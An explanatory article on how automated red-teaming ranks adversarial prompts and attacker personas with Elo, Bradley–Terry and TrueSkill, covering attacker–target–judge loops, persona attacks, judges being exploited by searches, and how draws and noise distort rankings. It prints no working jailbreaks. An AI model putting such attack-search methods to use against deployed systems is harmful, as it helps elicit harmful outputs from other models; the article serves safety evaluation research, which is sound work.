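# Ranking adversarial prompts and personas with TrueSkill and Elo in automated red-teaming, and how far the rankings can be trusted

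## What is being ranked, and what counts as a win

Automated red-teaming is the use of software, usually a language model, to search for inputs that make another model behave badly. It grew out of human red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful or biased answers out of a system before its release. Human testers are expensive, and long sessions with harmful text can distress them. Software eases both problems but produces far more attacks than anyone can read, so researchers rank them. Some use Elo, a rating system best known from chess, or TrueSkill, a later system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Both calculate a rating for each player from wins, losses and draws.

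Unlike chess, red-teaming has no built-in rule for who wins. Each attack is run against a model rather than against another attack, so someone has to decide how the model's responses determine which attack wins. That decision affects the ranking before any rating formula is applied.

### The loop that produces the candidates

The usual loop has three roles. An attacker, normally a language model told to find failures, proposes a candidate. The target, which is the model under attack, answers. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides how harmful the answer is. The software then keeps the best candidates, varies them and starts again.

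*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) ran this loop as a contest for places in a grid. The grid had one cell for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, so it could hold 100 prompts. At each step the software picked a prompt from the grid, and a language model rewrote it to fit a different cell. The target answered the new prompt, and the judge compared that answer with an answer to the prompt already in that cell. The winning prompt held the cell and could later be rewritten to make further prompts. The loop ran 2,000 times.

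In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use the same three roles but choose new tests based on the whole history of earlier ones. Their software averages the judge's risk scores for each category of harm and runs more of its later tests in categories with high averages, while still covering those it has hardly tried. They warn that the results describe what the search discovers, not how often failures occur in real use. The same limit applies to any ranking of the results, because the top candidate is the worst that one attacker produced against one target, and another attacker would have produced a different pool of candidates.

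A candidate can be an attack prompt, which is fixed text, or a persona, a written description of a user that the attacking model adopts when it writes prompts or holds a conversation. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) wrote two types of persona for *PersonaTeaming*. Their "red-teaming experts", such as a political strategist, have a profession and a set of behavioural traits. Their "regular AI users", such as a yoga instructor and a stay-at-home mother, are described in more personal detail, including religion, political views and wealth. A persona becomes an attack only when a model writes something in its voice, and the model can write something different each time. Ranking personas therefore means ranking whole families of prompts by the few that the model happened to write.

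### Why anyone ranks them

*Rainbow Teaming* uses its grid for the most routine purpose, choosing parents for the next round. A wrong verdict there does limited damage, because a slightly weaker prompt stays in a cell only until a better one replaces it.

Ranking also helps researchers pick a test set and decide what human reviewers should read. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used it for both in *PatchBench*. They wanted clear examples of models giving harmful help, so that other researchers could test methods for repairing such failures. They put 15,314 prompts to eight open models and collected 122,512 responses. A classifier removed the refusals and harmless answers, which left 6,380 failures. The researchers then ranked each model's failures with Elo, read the top 200 for each model and kept 50. The ranking cut the reading from 6,380 items to 1,600 at most. Because nobody read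 the failures ranked below 200, a ranking error near that cutoff could exclude a good example, but an error in the order of the top ten had no effect.

The most ambitious use of a ranking is to claim that one kind of user is riskier than another. The ranking is then the finding, so any error in it is an error in the result. The claim also depends on a language model playing a yoga instructor behaving like actual yoga instructors, which no tournament can show. Deng and colleagues concede that automated personas only approximate real human perspectives, and they built a second tool in which people write their own personas.

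### Three kinds of match

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on the definition of a win. A chatbot has a rule against encouraging customers to gamble with their savings. Two personas, each with a small inheritance, try to get it to approve a reckless plan. Ruth is a retired teacher who fears she has missed the boom. Marco trades shares at night and likes to sound like a professional. The chatbot tells Ruth, in two sentences and without reservation, to put the whole inheritance into one company. It gives Marco a page-long plan for borrowing to buy more shares than the inheritance would cover, and ends with a stern warning that he could lose everything.

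In a side-by-side match, the judge reads both responses and says which is worse. A judge who thinks about damage will pick the answer to Marco, because he can end up in debt while Ruth can lose only what she has, so Marco wins. Samvelyan and colleagues use this kind of match. They take a majority vote over several readings and swap the order of the responses to offset any preference for whichever comes first. Their judge ignores the prompts and looks only at the responses. Canesse and colleagues show their judge each prompt with its response, because they consider an answer harmful only if it serves the user's aim. The candidates they rank also ask for quite different things, from weapons to fraud, so a win can reflect a more harmful request as much as a more compliant answer.

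In a scored match, the judge scores each response on its own, and the higher score wins. Suppose the scale measures how completely the chatbot abandoned its rule, with 5 for an unreserved recommendation and 4 for one that carries a warning. Ruth then beats Marco 5 to 4 on the same pair of responses.

The reversal comes from the question put to the judge, not from the arithmetic. If the scale had measured likely losses, the two matches would probably have agreed. A scored match also needs a rule for when a difference in scores counts as a win. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes two such rules. It rates language models on coding questions rather than attacks, but the same choice applies. Under the relative rule, the higher score wins unless the gap is below 0.05, in which case the match is a draw. Under the absolute rule, each player passes or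 fails at a threshold of 0.55, and two passes make a draw. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 therefore give a win under the relative rule and a draw under the absolute one. In the paper's experiments, the relative rule separated the players more clearly, as one would expect, because it discards less information.

Many red-teaming judges offer no such choice. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges, four of which return only a yes or a no. With such a judge, any two successful attacks draw, and so do any two failures.

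Deng and colleagues' system compares a newly generated persona with the current one and keeps the one with the higher score, or the new one if they tie. The score, between 0 and 1, measures how well the persona suits the prompt it is about to rewrite. The judge assigns it before the target has answered anything, so a win only predicts a good attack, and a persona could keep winning without ever getting a harmful response.

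The remaining option is to match each persona against the target chatbot instead of against the other persona. A persona wins if the chatbot gives the forbidden advice. In this case Ruth and Marco both win, which leaves them tied, and only repeated attempts can separate them. If each tries ten times and Marco succeeds seven times but Ruth only twice, Marco ranks higher, and Ruth's perfect 5 starts to look like luck.

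This arrangement resembles an exam more than a chess tournament, with the target as the pupil and the attack as the question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, takes this view and makes a model's chance of resisting depend on its robustness minus the strength of the attack. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that the simplest statistical model of exams has the same mathematical form as the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from their results. Attacks and targets can therefore share one scale even though attacks never play each other. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes real tournaments of this kind, in which five university teams with automated attackers faced five teams that had built safe coding assistants.

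A match against the target is harder to judge in one respect, because the judge needs a fixed line between success and failure and has no second response for comparison. *AdversaBench* (2026) stresses that confirming a failure is a different task from choosing between answer A and answer B. The organiser must also decide how many attempts count as one match, because an attack that gets fifty tries and needs only one success will look far stronger than one that gets a single try.

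An attack can lose for several reasons. Many deployed systems put a filter in front of the model, and a blocked attack leaves no record of what it would have achieved. Without a record of what stopped each attack, a strong attack caught by the filter counts as the same loss as a weak one the model refused. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, let the target answer even when the filter blocks the attack. The judge scores that hidden answer, which nobody receives, and the platform records whether the filter or the target stopped the attack. A thirty-round run with a deliberately minimal defence showed why this is needed. The defence appeared to have a perfect record, but it had blocked nothing, and the target had declined all thirty attacks unaided.

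Outside red-teaming, *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) reports tournaments in which fifty personas played a board game against one another and received TrueSkill ratings. The game's rules determined the winner, so the study is a useful test of whether personas differ in skill at all. It is a poor guide to red-teaming, where much of the difficulty is in defining a win.

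### Where chance gets into a match

Even once the definition is settled, a rematch between Ruth and Marco may end differently for reasons that have nothing to do with either of them.

The target's sampling is one source of noise. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a different verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) on at least one of the twenty tries. Canesse and colleagues avoid most of this by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its likeliest next word. Larsen's figures suggest that some noise remains even then. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of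 requests still got inconsistent verdicts, which he attributes to small differences in hardware arithmetic and to the judge. His requests were not disguised. Within each model, the requests that got help more often also got less consistent verdicts. Red-teaming loops select for prompts that get help, so verdicts on their candidates may well be less consistent than on his requests, though he didn't test that.

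When the candidate is a persona such as Ruth, the attacking model writes new text in every match, so its sampling adds variation that a fixed attack prompt doesn't have. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran an attacking model at a high temperature, 0.9, against three leading models. He held only one conversation for each of 15 pairings of goal and target, and acknowledges that this leaves the variation from the attacker unmeasured. On three turns the attacker refused to write an attack, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks and may have looked tougher than it was. In earlier trials with longer conversations, the attacker gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. A persona whose attacker did that would lose the match even if the persona itself were effective.

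A judge may also give different verdicts on the same pair, or disagree with another judge given the same instructions. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that a success label means little unless it is reported with the target, the sampling settings and the judge.

The last source is the choice of task. If Ruth had asked about shares and Marco about tax, the easier subject could have decided the match. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that, on average, changing the area of risk named in the instructions shifted the odds of a harmful response by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31.

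In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured several of these influences together. They scored models for safety in Norwegian on a scale of 0 to 100, varying the target, the judge and the model that asks the probing questions, which they call the auditor. The target accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores, with a partial η² of 0.52 (1 would mean that it explained all the variation the other factors did not). The partial η² was 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. For safe models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points. The average of nine runs differed by 0.9, partly because those nine were among the ten.

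Gautam and colleagues were comparing targets, so it suited their purpose for the target to account for a large share of the variation in results. Anyone ranking candidates wants the attacking side to explain the results, because variation from the target and the judge makes candidates harder to compare. The auditors in their study were also different models, not personas played by one model, and the gap between the personas Ruth and Marco could easily be smaller than the gap between two auditors.

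Repeating matches averages out random variation from sampling, but it doesn't correct for a judge's consistent bias or a set of tasks that happens to suit Marco. Fixing the judge, the tasks and the temperature makes matches easier to repeat, but the results then establish only who wins under those settings. Zhang and colleagues found that different pairings of attacker and judge led their search to different failures, so when a search learns from the judge's verdicts, the choice of judge also affects which candidates there are to rank.

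## How Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill turn wins into ratings

Once the organiser has defined a win, a tournament produces a list of who met whom and how each match ended. Elo, the Bradley–Terry model and TrueSkill all turn this list into ratings by assuming that each candidate has a hidden strength and that the chance of winning depends on the difference between two candidates' strengths. Good ratings make the recorded results likely. The systems differ in whether they process matches one at a time or all together, and in whether they record how uncertain each rating is.

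### Elo: a correction after every match

Elo starts every candidate on the same number, say 1500. Before a match it calculates an expected score E, which is simply the chance of winning if draws are impossible. For a candidate whose rating is D points above its opponent's,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 0.91. After the match, the candidate's rating R changes to

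new R = R + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. The term S − E is the surprise, and the opponent loses exactly what the candidate gains.

The K-factor, K, sets how far a surprising result moves a rating. With K = 32, a win between equals gains the winner 16 points. A candidate that starts 400 points ahead gains only 3 for winning, and one that starts 400 behind gains 29. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. *Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006) describes the choice as a trade-off between speed and stability. A large K brings a rating close to the right value quickly, but single results then keep shifting it noticeably.

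For example, suppose one persona would beat another in 60% of matches, a gap of 70 points. If both ratings start exactly right and K is 32, two upsets in a row put the weaker persona ahead, and the chance of that in any two matches is 16%. A smaller K would prevent this reversal, but a new candidate would then need many more matches to move away from its starting rating.

### Bradley–Terry: one fit to all the matches

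The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve on a different scale. If candidates i and j have strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, the probability that i wins is

pᵢⱼ = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

One unit of θ equals about 174 Elo points. What changes is the fitting. Let yᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j. The likelihood of the whole record is then

L = ∏ pᵢⱼ^yᵢⱼ

with the product taken over every ordered pair. A batch fit finds the strengths that make L as large as possible. At that point each candidate's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts for it against the opponents it met, so a candidate with a hard schedule gets credit for it.

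The order of the matches has no effect on L, but an Elo update uses only the latest match to take one small step towards the same fit. If Marco, the night-time share trader from the earlier example, wins three of his four matches against Ruth, the retired teacher, the batch fit gives him odds of three to one, which is a lead of 191 Elo points. Elo with K = 32 puts him only 48 points ahead if his loss came last, or 63 if it came first.

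The batch figure is still not trustworthy, because it rests on only four matches and the standard error of the 191-point gap is about 200 points. If Marco had won all four, the fit would have failed, because raising his strength always makes a perfect record more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a penalty or a prior that pulls strengths towards the middle. Red-teamers are likely to need it, since some attacks fail every time.

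A batch fit needs all the match results at once. Weng and Lin (2011), in *A Bayesian Approximation Method for Online Ranking*, consider it suitable when the dataset is not large, and prefer updating match by match for large systems that keep receiving results. A red-teaming tournament normally ends with a saved file of a few thousand matches, which is small enough for a batch fit. *Polyrating* (2024) advises against using approximate online systems to rate language models because they were built for millions of players whose skills change.

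The evidence from practice is less one-sided. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested Elo and Bradley–Terry on 244,978 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Elo predicted held-out matches better, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. They attribute the difference to uneven scheduling, since some models had thirty times as many matches as others. On a second set of 2,858 evenly scheduled matches, both methods scored 0.87. Red-teamers can schedule their matches evenly, so the second result is probably the better guide for them, and it gives no reason to prefer Elo.

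### TrueSkill: a rating with an uncertainty

An Elo rating doesn't show how many matches it is based on. Chess organizations therefore call a player's rating provisional for about the first twenty games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006) made uncertainty part of the rating itself in TrueSkill, a system Microsoft used to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service.

TrueSkill represents each candidate's skill as a Gaussian distribution, with the mean μ as the best estimate and the standard deviation σ as the uncertainty in that estimate. In a match, a candidate's performance is its skill plus random noise with standard deviation β, and the candidate with the higher performance wins. For a persona, β has to cover all the sampling noise from the attacker, the target and the judge.

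Before a match between candidates 1 and 2, the difference between their performances has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

The chance that candidate 1 wins is therefore Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

After the match, Bayes' rule reweights every possible skill by how well it explains the result. If candidate 1 wins, low values of its skill become less plausible. The reweighted curve is lopsided, so TrueSkill replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance, and the next match can again start from two numbers. With t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c and no possibility of a draw, a win for candidate 1 gives

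new μ₁ = μ₁ + (σ₁²/c) × v(t)

new μ₂ = μ₂ − (σ₂²/c) × v(t)

new σ² = σ² × (1 − (σ²/c²) × w(t)), for each candidate with its own σ

The two functions are v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) and w(t) = v(t) × (v(t) + t), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The first controls how far the means move and the second how much the uncertainty shrinks. Both grow with the surprise:

| t | Winner's chance beforehand | v(t) | w(t) |
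|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 2.37 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Elo and Bradley–Terry now normally use a logistic curve, while TrueSkill uses a Gaussian. The two are almost the same for close matches, but Weng and Lin point out that the logistic curve gives a weak candidate a better chance. For example, when the logistic curve gives a weak candidate a 1.8% chance of winning, the matching Gaussian gives 0.6%.

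The usual defaults are μ = 25, σ = 25/3 (about 8.33), β = 25/6 (about 4.17), τ = 25/300 (about 0.083) and a draw probability of 0.1. The first four are the Xbox Live settings. The draw probability is the default in Heungsub Lee's Python package *TrueSkill* (2018), whereas Herbrich and colleagues set it from the draws they counted in each type of game.

The setting τ allows for players whose skill changes. Before each match, the software adds τ² to each candidate's variance because σ could otherwise only shrink (Moser, 2010, *The Math Behind TrueSkill*). A fixed attack prompt does not learn, so τ = 0 is the natural choice if the attacker, target and judge also stay the same. A positive τ keeps the ratings moving however many matches are played.

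### A first match and an upset

Suppose Ruth and Marco are both new, with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and the draw margin and τ are both 0. Then c² = 2 × 17.36 + 2 × 69.44 = 173.6, so c = 13.18. The means are equal, so t = 0, v = 0.80 and w = 0.64. If Marco wins, each mean moves by 69.44/13.18 × 0.80, or 4.2 points, so his rises to 29.2 and Ruth's falls to 20.8. Each variance shrinks by a quarter, so both σ fall to 7.2. Lee's package with its default settings gives 29.4, 20.6 and 7.17, mainly because a win is slightly stronger evidence when a draw was also possible.

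That one match also raises Marco's predicted chance of winning a rematch from 50% to 76%. The size of the jump depends on the defaults, which make the spread of skills twice as wide as the noise in a performance. With these defaults, the stronger of two randomly chosen newcomers would win about 85% of matches. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025) uses a default spread six times as wide as the noise, which would raise that figure to 95%.

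Those ratios may suit games of skill. Herbrich and colleagues noticed that games of chance, such as single games of backgammon, had a much narrower range of skills on Xbox Live. A tournament between personas played by the same attacking model could easily be closer to backgammon. The default settings would then move the ratings too much after early results, and a larger β or a smaller starting σ would be more sensible.

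Two established personas, Helen with μ = 30 and Omar with μ = 25, both have σ = 1.5. TrueSkill gives Helen a 79% chance of winning, but Omar wins. The surprise is greater than in the first match, with v = 1.37 instead of 0.80. Even so, each mean moves by only 0.49, to 29.5 for Helen and 25.5 for Omar, because σ²/c is 0.36 instead of 5.27. Helen would still be the favourite in a rematch, at 74%. If both had been newcomers with these means, the upset would have moved each mean by 5.6 points.

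A match can change the two candidates' ratings by different amounts. If a newcomer at 25 beats an established candidate at 25 with σ = 1.5, the newcomer gains 5.4 points and the opponent loses less than 0.2. The match also lowers the newcomer's σ more than a match against another newcomer would, to 6.4 instead of 7.2.

The upset reduces the system's uncertainty about both Helen and Omar. Each σ falls from 1.50 to 1.47, slightly further than it would have if Helen had won. A persona with erratic results can therefore end up with as small a σ as a steady one, because σ measures how much evidence the formula has taken in, not whether that evidence is consistent.

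### Which number to rank by

TrueSkill gives each candidate a mean μ and an uncertainty σ, so the list can be sorted in more than one way. Xbox Live ranked players by μ − 3σ, a cautious score. Herbrich and colleagues call this the 1% lower quantile, though under an exact normal distribution the chance that the true skill is lower is closer to 0.1%. A newcomer scores 25 − 25 = 0 and needs repeated wins to reach the top.

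The opposite is an exploratory score, μ + λσ, which favours candidates that might turn out to be strong. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, use it to improve system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts work. They treat each training step as a small tournament and update the TrueSkill ratings from the order in which the prompts finish. Prompts with a higher μ + λσ are then more likely to be picked for the next step. A prompt made by editing another starts with its parent's μ and a larger σ, so it soon gets a chance to compete. The experiments did not involve attacks, but a red-teaming loop that breeds new attacks from old ones could use the same rule.

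Applied to the four personas after their matches, with λ = 1, the scores give three different orders:

| Persona | μ | σ | Cautious, μ − 3σ | Exploratory, μ + σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 29.5 | 1.5 | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Marco | 29.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 36.4 |
| Omar | 25.5 | 1.5 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| Ruth | 20.8 | 7.2 | −0.8 | 28.0 |

Marco ranks second by μ, third by the cautious score and first by the exploratory score. Ruth has lost her only match but still ranks above Omar on the exploratory score. The cautious score suits a published claim that one persona is riskier than another, because it keeps a persona from ranking at the top after a few lucky wins. It works poorly for choosing what to test next, because it gives a dangerous but little-tested attack a low rank.

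TrueSkill also uses uncertainty to choose opponents. Its match quality is

q = √(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2c²))

TrueSkill's match quality, q, is the chance of a draw relative to the highest possible chance, as the draw margin shrinks to zero. It is 0.45 for two newcomers and 0.94 for two candidates with equal means and σ = 1.5. Herbrich and colleagues argue that a balanced match is also informative, because its result is hard to predict. Match quality works for finding one candidate an opponent, but not for choosing among all possible pairs, because it is highest for candidates with equal means and small σ, whose match would barely change either rating. A better method is to pick the candidate with the largest σ first, then the opponent that gives the highest q.

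Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) schedule matches in much this way in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, with language models as judges. They wanted to place 2,066 sentences from real reports in an existing ranking of 42 phrases that express doubt, such as "cannot be excluded". They started each sentence at μ = 25 and repeatedly matched it against the phrase it was most likely to draw with. They stopped when the sentence's rank had stayed the same for ten steps, or after a hundred steps. Placing a sentence cost 4.5 cents on average.

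### What to do with draws

Against a well-defended target, most matches may end in draws because the target refuses both candidates. The standard rules treat a draw as evidence that the two candidates are equally strong. Elo gives each candidate half a win, which pulls unequal ratings together. Chatbot Arena's online version of Bradley–Terry counts a draw as a simultaneous win and loss, which has the same effect. *Polyrating* describes two extensions of the batch Bradley–Terry model, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, that add a parameter for draws.

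TrueSkill counts a match as a draw when the two performances are within a margin ε of each other. The software works out ε from the draw probability:

ε = √2 × β × Φ⁻¹((1 + draw probability)/2)

At the default draw probability of 0.1, the draw margin ε is 0.74 points. After a win, v and w use t − ε/c instead of t. A draw uses different versions of v and w, and the update moves the two means towards each other.

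When two newcomers draw, Lee's package leaves both means at 25 and cuts both σ values from 8.33 to 6.46, whereas a win cuts them only to 7.17. A draw counts as stronger evidence because it limits the difference in performance from both sides. (Microsoft Research's online guide to TrueSkill says that a draw between even players does not reduce the uncertainty, which contradicts both the paper's formula and the package.) If Ruth and Marco both fail against a target that refuses everything, their ratings become more certain than if one of them had got through, even though the target would have refused any two personas, however different.

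Lee recommends setting the draw probability to match the game, for instance 0.60 if 60% of matches are draws. At 0.60, a win between newcomers moves each mean by 5.5 points instead of 4.4. This barely reduces the problem with double failures, because a draw still cuts σ to about 6.6.

The distortion from draws depends on the target. If a judge returns only success or failure, and two personas succeed independently in 6% and 2% of attempts, they will draw 92% of their matches, and the first will win about three-quarters of the rest. Counting each draw as half a win gives the first persona an average score of 52%, a lead of 14 Elo points. Leaving draws out gives it a lead of 198 points. Against a weaker target, the same personas might succeed 75% and 50% of the time. They would then draw half their matches, and the lead would be 89 points with draws counted and 191 without.

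Leaving out draws therefore gives nearly the same gap against both targets, while counting them makes the gap depend heavily on the target's defences. This is because, if the two candidates succeed or fail independently, each one's share of wins in decisive matches depends only on the ratio between their odds of success. But without draws, the ratings no longer show whether the attacks work 6% or 75% of the time, and 92 of every 100 matches against the stronger target go unused.

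Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on about 160,000 real matches between language models from three arena datasets. Between 30% and 40% of the matches were draws. They went through the matches in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings, either after every match or only after decisive ones. Skipping the updates for draws improved the predictions by 1–3%, according to their summary, even though they still had to predict draws. The average improvement was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for online Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (another system that tracks uncertainty) and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so the gain came from leaving out draws.

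These are relative gains on accuracies below 50%, so even Elo's improvement is only a percentage point or two. The case is weak for TrueSkill, whose accuracy hardly changed on one dataset and, on another, became slightly worse at picking the winner of decisive matches. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo gains most because it doesn't track uncertainty. But their online Bradley–Terry doesn't either, and its update has the same form as Elo's, so the real reason may be step size.

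They also found that models with close ratings were hardly more likely to draw than models far apart, but a draw was 37% more likely when the question was rated as very easy, because both models got it right. This matters more for red-teaming than their first finding, because draws would also be more likely when the target is so hard to attack that both candidates fail. The reasoning applies to attacks too, although the evidence comes from chat models and the size of the gain may be different.

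A rating model can also let the chance of a draw depend on how strong the two players are, as *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) does for correspondence chess. That would suit attacks, because two weak ones fail together far more often than two middling ones. TrueSkill's margin can't represent this, since it makes draws depend only on the difference in strength between the candidates. Red-teamers can also avoid most draws by removing failed attacks before the tournament, as Canesse and colleagues did, or by asking the judge which response is worse instead of whether each one is harmful.

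The simplest defensible way to handle draws in a small tournament is probably to compute the ratings twice, with and without them. If the order changes, the ranking depends on what a double failure means, and more matches of the same kind won't show which interpretation is right.

### What the formulas take for granted

All three systems give each candidate a single strength. A persona that is very good at obtaining bad financial advice but hopeless at obtaining bad medical advice gets one number in between, which depends on how many matches of each kind it played. A single strength also can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

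They also use only the result of a match and ignore the margin. Graepel and Herbrich defend this as a deliberate choice, because almost any game produces a finishing order and because rewarding big wins would tempt players to chase points instead of victories. The second reason hardly applies to prompts, which don't choose how to play, although a loop that breeds new candidates from the top-rated ones could produce a similar effect. When a judge has scored two responses 5 and 1, recording only a win discards the size of the difference, which the judge has already measured.

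The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate matches, which is correct only if the matches are independent once the strengths are known. Rabaey and colleagues fed 34,440 comparisons into TrueSkill as independent matches, though all of them came from the same four judges. If the judges all prefer long answers, the same bias affects every match, but σ still shrinks. Reusing responses causes a similar problem. If an organiser saves one answer that Marco obtained and enters it in twenty matches, the results measure that answer much better than they measure Marco's skill, but his σ falls as if he had attacked twenty times.

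Ratings are meaningful only within their pool. Adding ten points to every μ would leave every prediction unchanged, and as Landfried and Mocskos note, the starting value is arbitrary. A persona rated 35 among weak attackers may be less dangerous than one rated 20 among strong attackers, and neither number is a probability of harm. Even within one tournament, two ratings are comparable only if enough matches connect them. If personas that ask about money face only each other, and personas that ask about medicine do the same, the matches provide no evidence of which group is stronger. The software will still rank both groups in a single list, because every persona started at 25.

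## The case for rating candidates by head-to-head matches

Researchers who rank attacks by head-to-head matches generally know that the rating formulas are simplifications. They use ratings anyway because they believe judges compare two responses more reliably than they score one, and because a rating can combine results that are too few or too scattered to mean much separately. TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates also help them decide what to test next, and a ranking based on comparisons may still hold after the target changes.

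### Comparing two responses instead of scoring one

Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for filling each cell of their grid by comparison. The first is that, in earlier research, language models agreed with people more often when choosing between two answers than when grading a single answer. They expect this to matter most in a search, because software that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will eventually find ones that exploit the grader's mistakes. The second is that once the saved prompts reach the maximum score on a fixed scale, no new prompt can beat them and the search stalls, whereas a judge that compares can still pick the more harmful of two very harmful responses.

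They tested this on one small target, Llama 2-chat 7B, by replacing the judge that compares responses with Llama Guard, a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. A new prompt took over a cell if its response got a higher probability than the saved prompt's response. This version had a higher attack success rate than the original as measured by Llama Guard but a lower one as measured by GPT-4, which suggests that it had found prompts suited to Llama Guard in particular. It also made few further changes to the grid once Llama Guard's probabilities had reached 1, while the original kept replacing prompts.

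Both results fit the argument, but the two versions used different judges as well as different questions. Llama 2 70B, a general model, compared responses, while a specialised classifier scored them. A cleaner test would have used one model for both jobs. Continued replacements are also weak evidence of progress, because a judge that chose at random between equally harmful responses would keep replacing prompts too. Comparing also took four judge calls per step, two for each order of the responses, where a classifier needs one.

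*Rainbow Teaming* also kept no ratings, so the experiment supports comparing responses but has no bearing on Elo or TrueSkill.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Cannot See the Forest for the Trees*, found the same ceiling effect when they ranked whole attack methods. At least three methods had a 100% success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so success rates could not separate them. An existing five-point scale was little better, because a vague response and a detailed, usable one both received the top mark.

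They therefore collected the responses that nine methods obtained for the same goals and had several language models vote on which of two responses was more harmful. Both responses in a match answered the same goal, so no method could win by asking for something worse. A tied vote, possible only with an even number of judges, went to the response listed first, so no match ended in a draw.

Yang and colleagues then turned the verdicts into a ranking with three methods. Elo was one, and they ran it twice, once with the matches in random order and once with updates only at the end of each round, so that order within a round had no effect. HodgeRank looks for the strengths θ that make this sum as small as possible:

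Σ wᵢⱼ × (yᵢⱼ − (θᵢ − θⱼ))²

Here yᵢⱼ is +1 if method i beat method j and −1 if it lost, and wᵢⱼ is the number of matches between them. Rank Centrality uses a random walk among the methods that tends to move from losers to winners, and ranks each method by how much time the walk spends there.

All four rankings put the researchers' own method first and GPTFuzzer and CodeChameleon at the bottom. Some of the others changed places, as a chart shows, but without a rank correlation it is hard to say how close the four orders were. Because all four rankings came from the same verdicts, their agreement shows only that the choice of formula made little difference at the top and bottom, not that the judges were right or that a new set of responses would produce the same order.

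The ranking showed something that success rates miss. CodeChameleon succeeded in 82% of attempts on average in the benchmark figures that Yang and colleagues quote, but its responses lost most of their matches. If the judges were right, it often got past the target's defences without obtaining much useful content.

### Combining scattered results

A plain win rate can rank players without a rating formula, but *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) points out that it gives every match the same weight, so a player who meets weak opponents looks strong. To correct for this, the paper rated generators, which produce artificial data, by their matches against discriminators, which try to tell that data from real data.

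LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, a website launched in 2024 by the group behind Chatbot Arena, takes the idea further. In its first game, people try to make a language model say a forbidden word. Each round is a match between a player and a model paired with a prompt. The prompt belongs to the defending side because it sets the challenge and is not the player's attack.

The obvious approach is to give every combination its own Elo rating. With 10 models and 100 prompts, that makes 1,000 opponents, and 5,000 rounds would give each of them only five results. LMSYS considered this too slow. It would also leave one number for each pair, with no way to tell whether the model or the prompt had made the round difficult. Their "extended Elo" gives every model and every prompt a strength of its own and adds the two together:

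P(player wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^(m + r))

where a is the player's strength, m the model's and r the prompt's. The defending side now has 110 unknown strengths instead of 1,000, and the same 5,000 rounds supply 500 results for each model and 50 for each prompt.

After each round, the software changes the player's strength by a fixed multiple of the surprise, as in ordinary Elo. It changes the model's and the prompt's strengths by the same amount each, in the opposite direction. A multiple of 0.18 on this scale corresponds to K = 32.

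The same formula would suit personas. If Marco kept drawing harder tasks than Ruth, the formula would account for the tasks' strengths and lower his rating less for each loss. Outside red-teaming, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) similarly gives each question a difficulty rating when it rates pairs of debating strategies that work together on the answer.

Adding strengths assumes that a prompt is equally hard to win with, in terms of odds, on every model. If one chatbot guards well against bad medical advice and another against bad financial advice, sums cannot describe both, and only separate ratings for each combination of prompt and model would show the difference. LMSYS's announcement bases its claim of efficiency on a count of unknowns and does not measure how much sooner the ratings settle.

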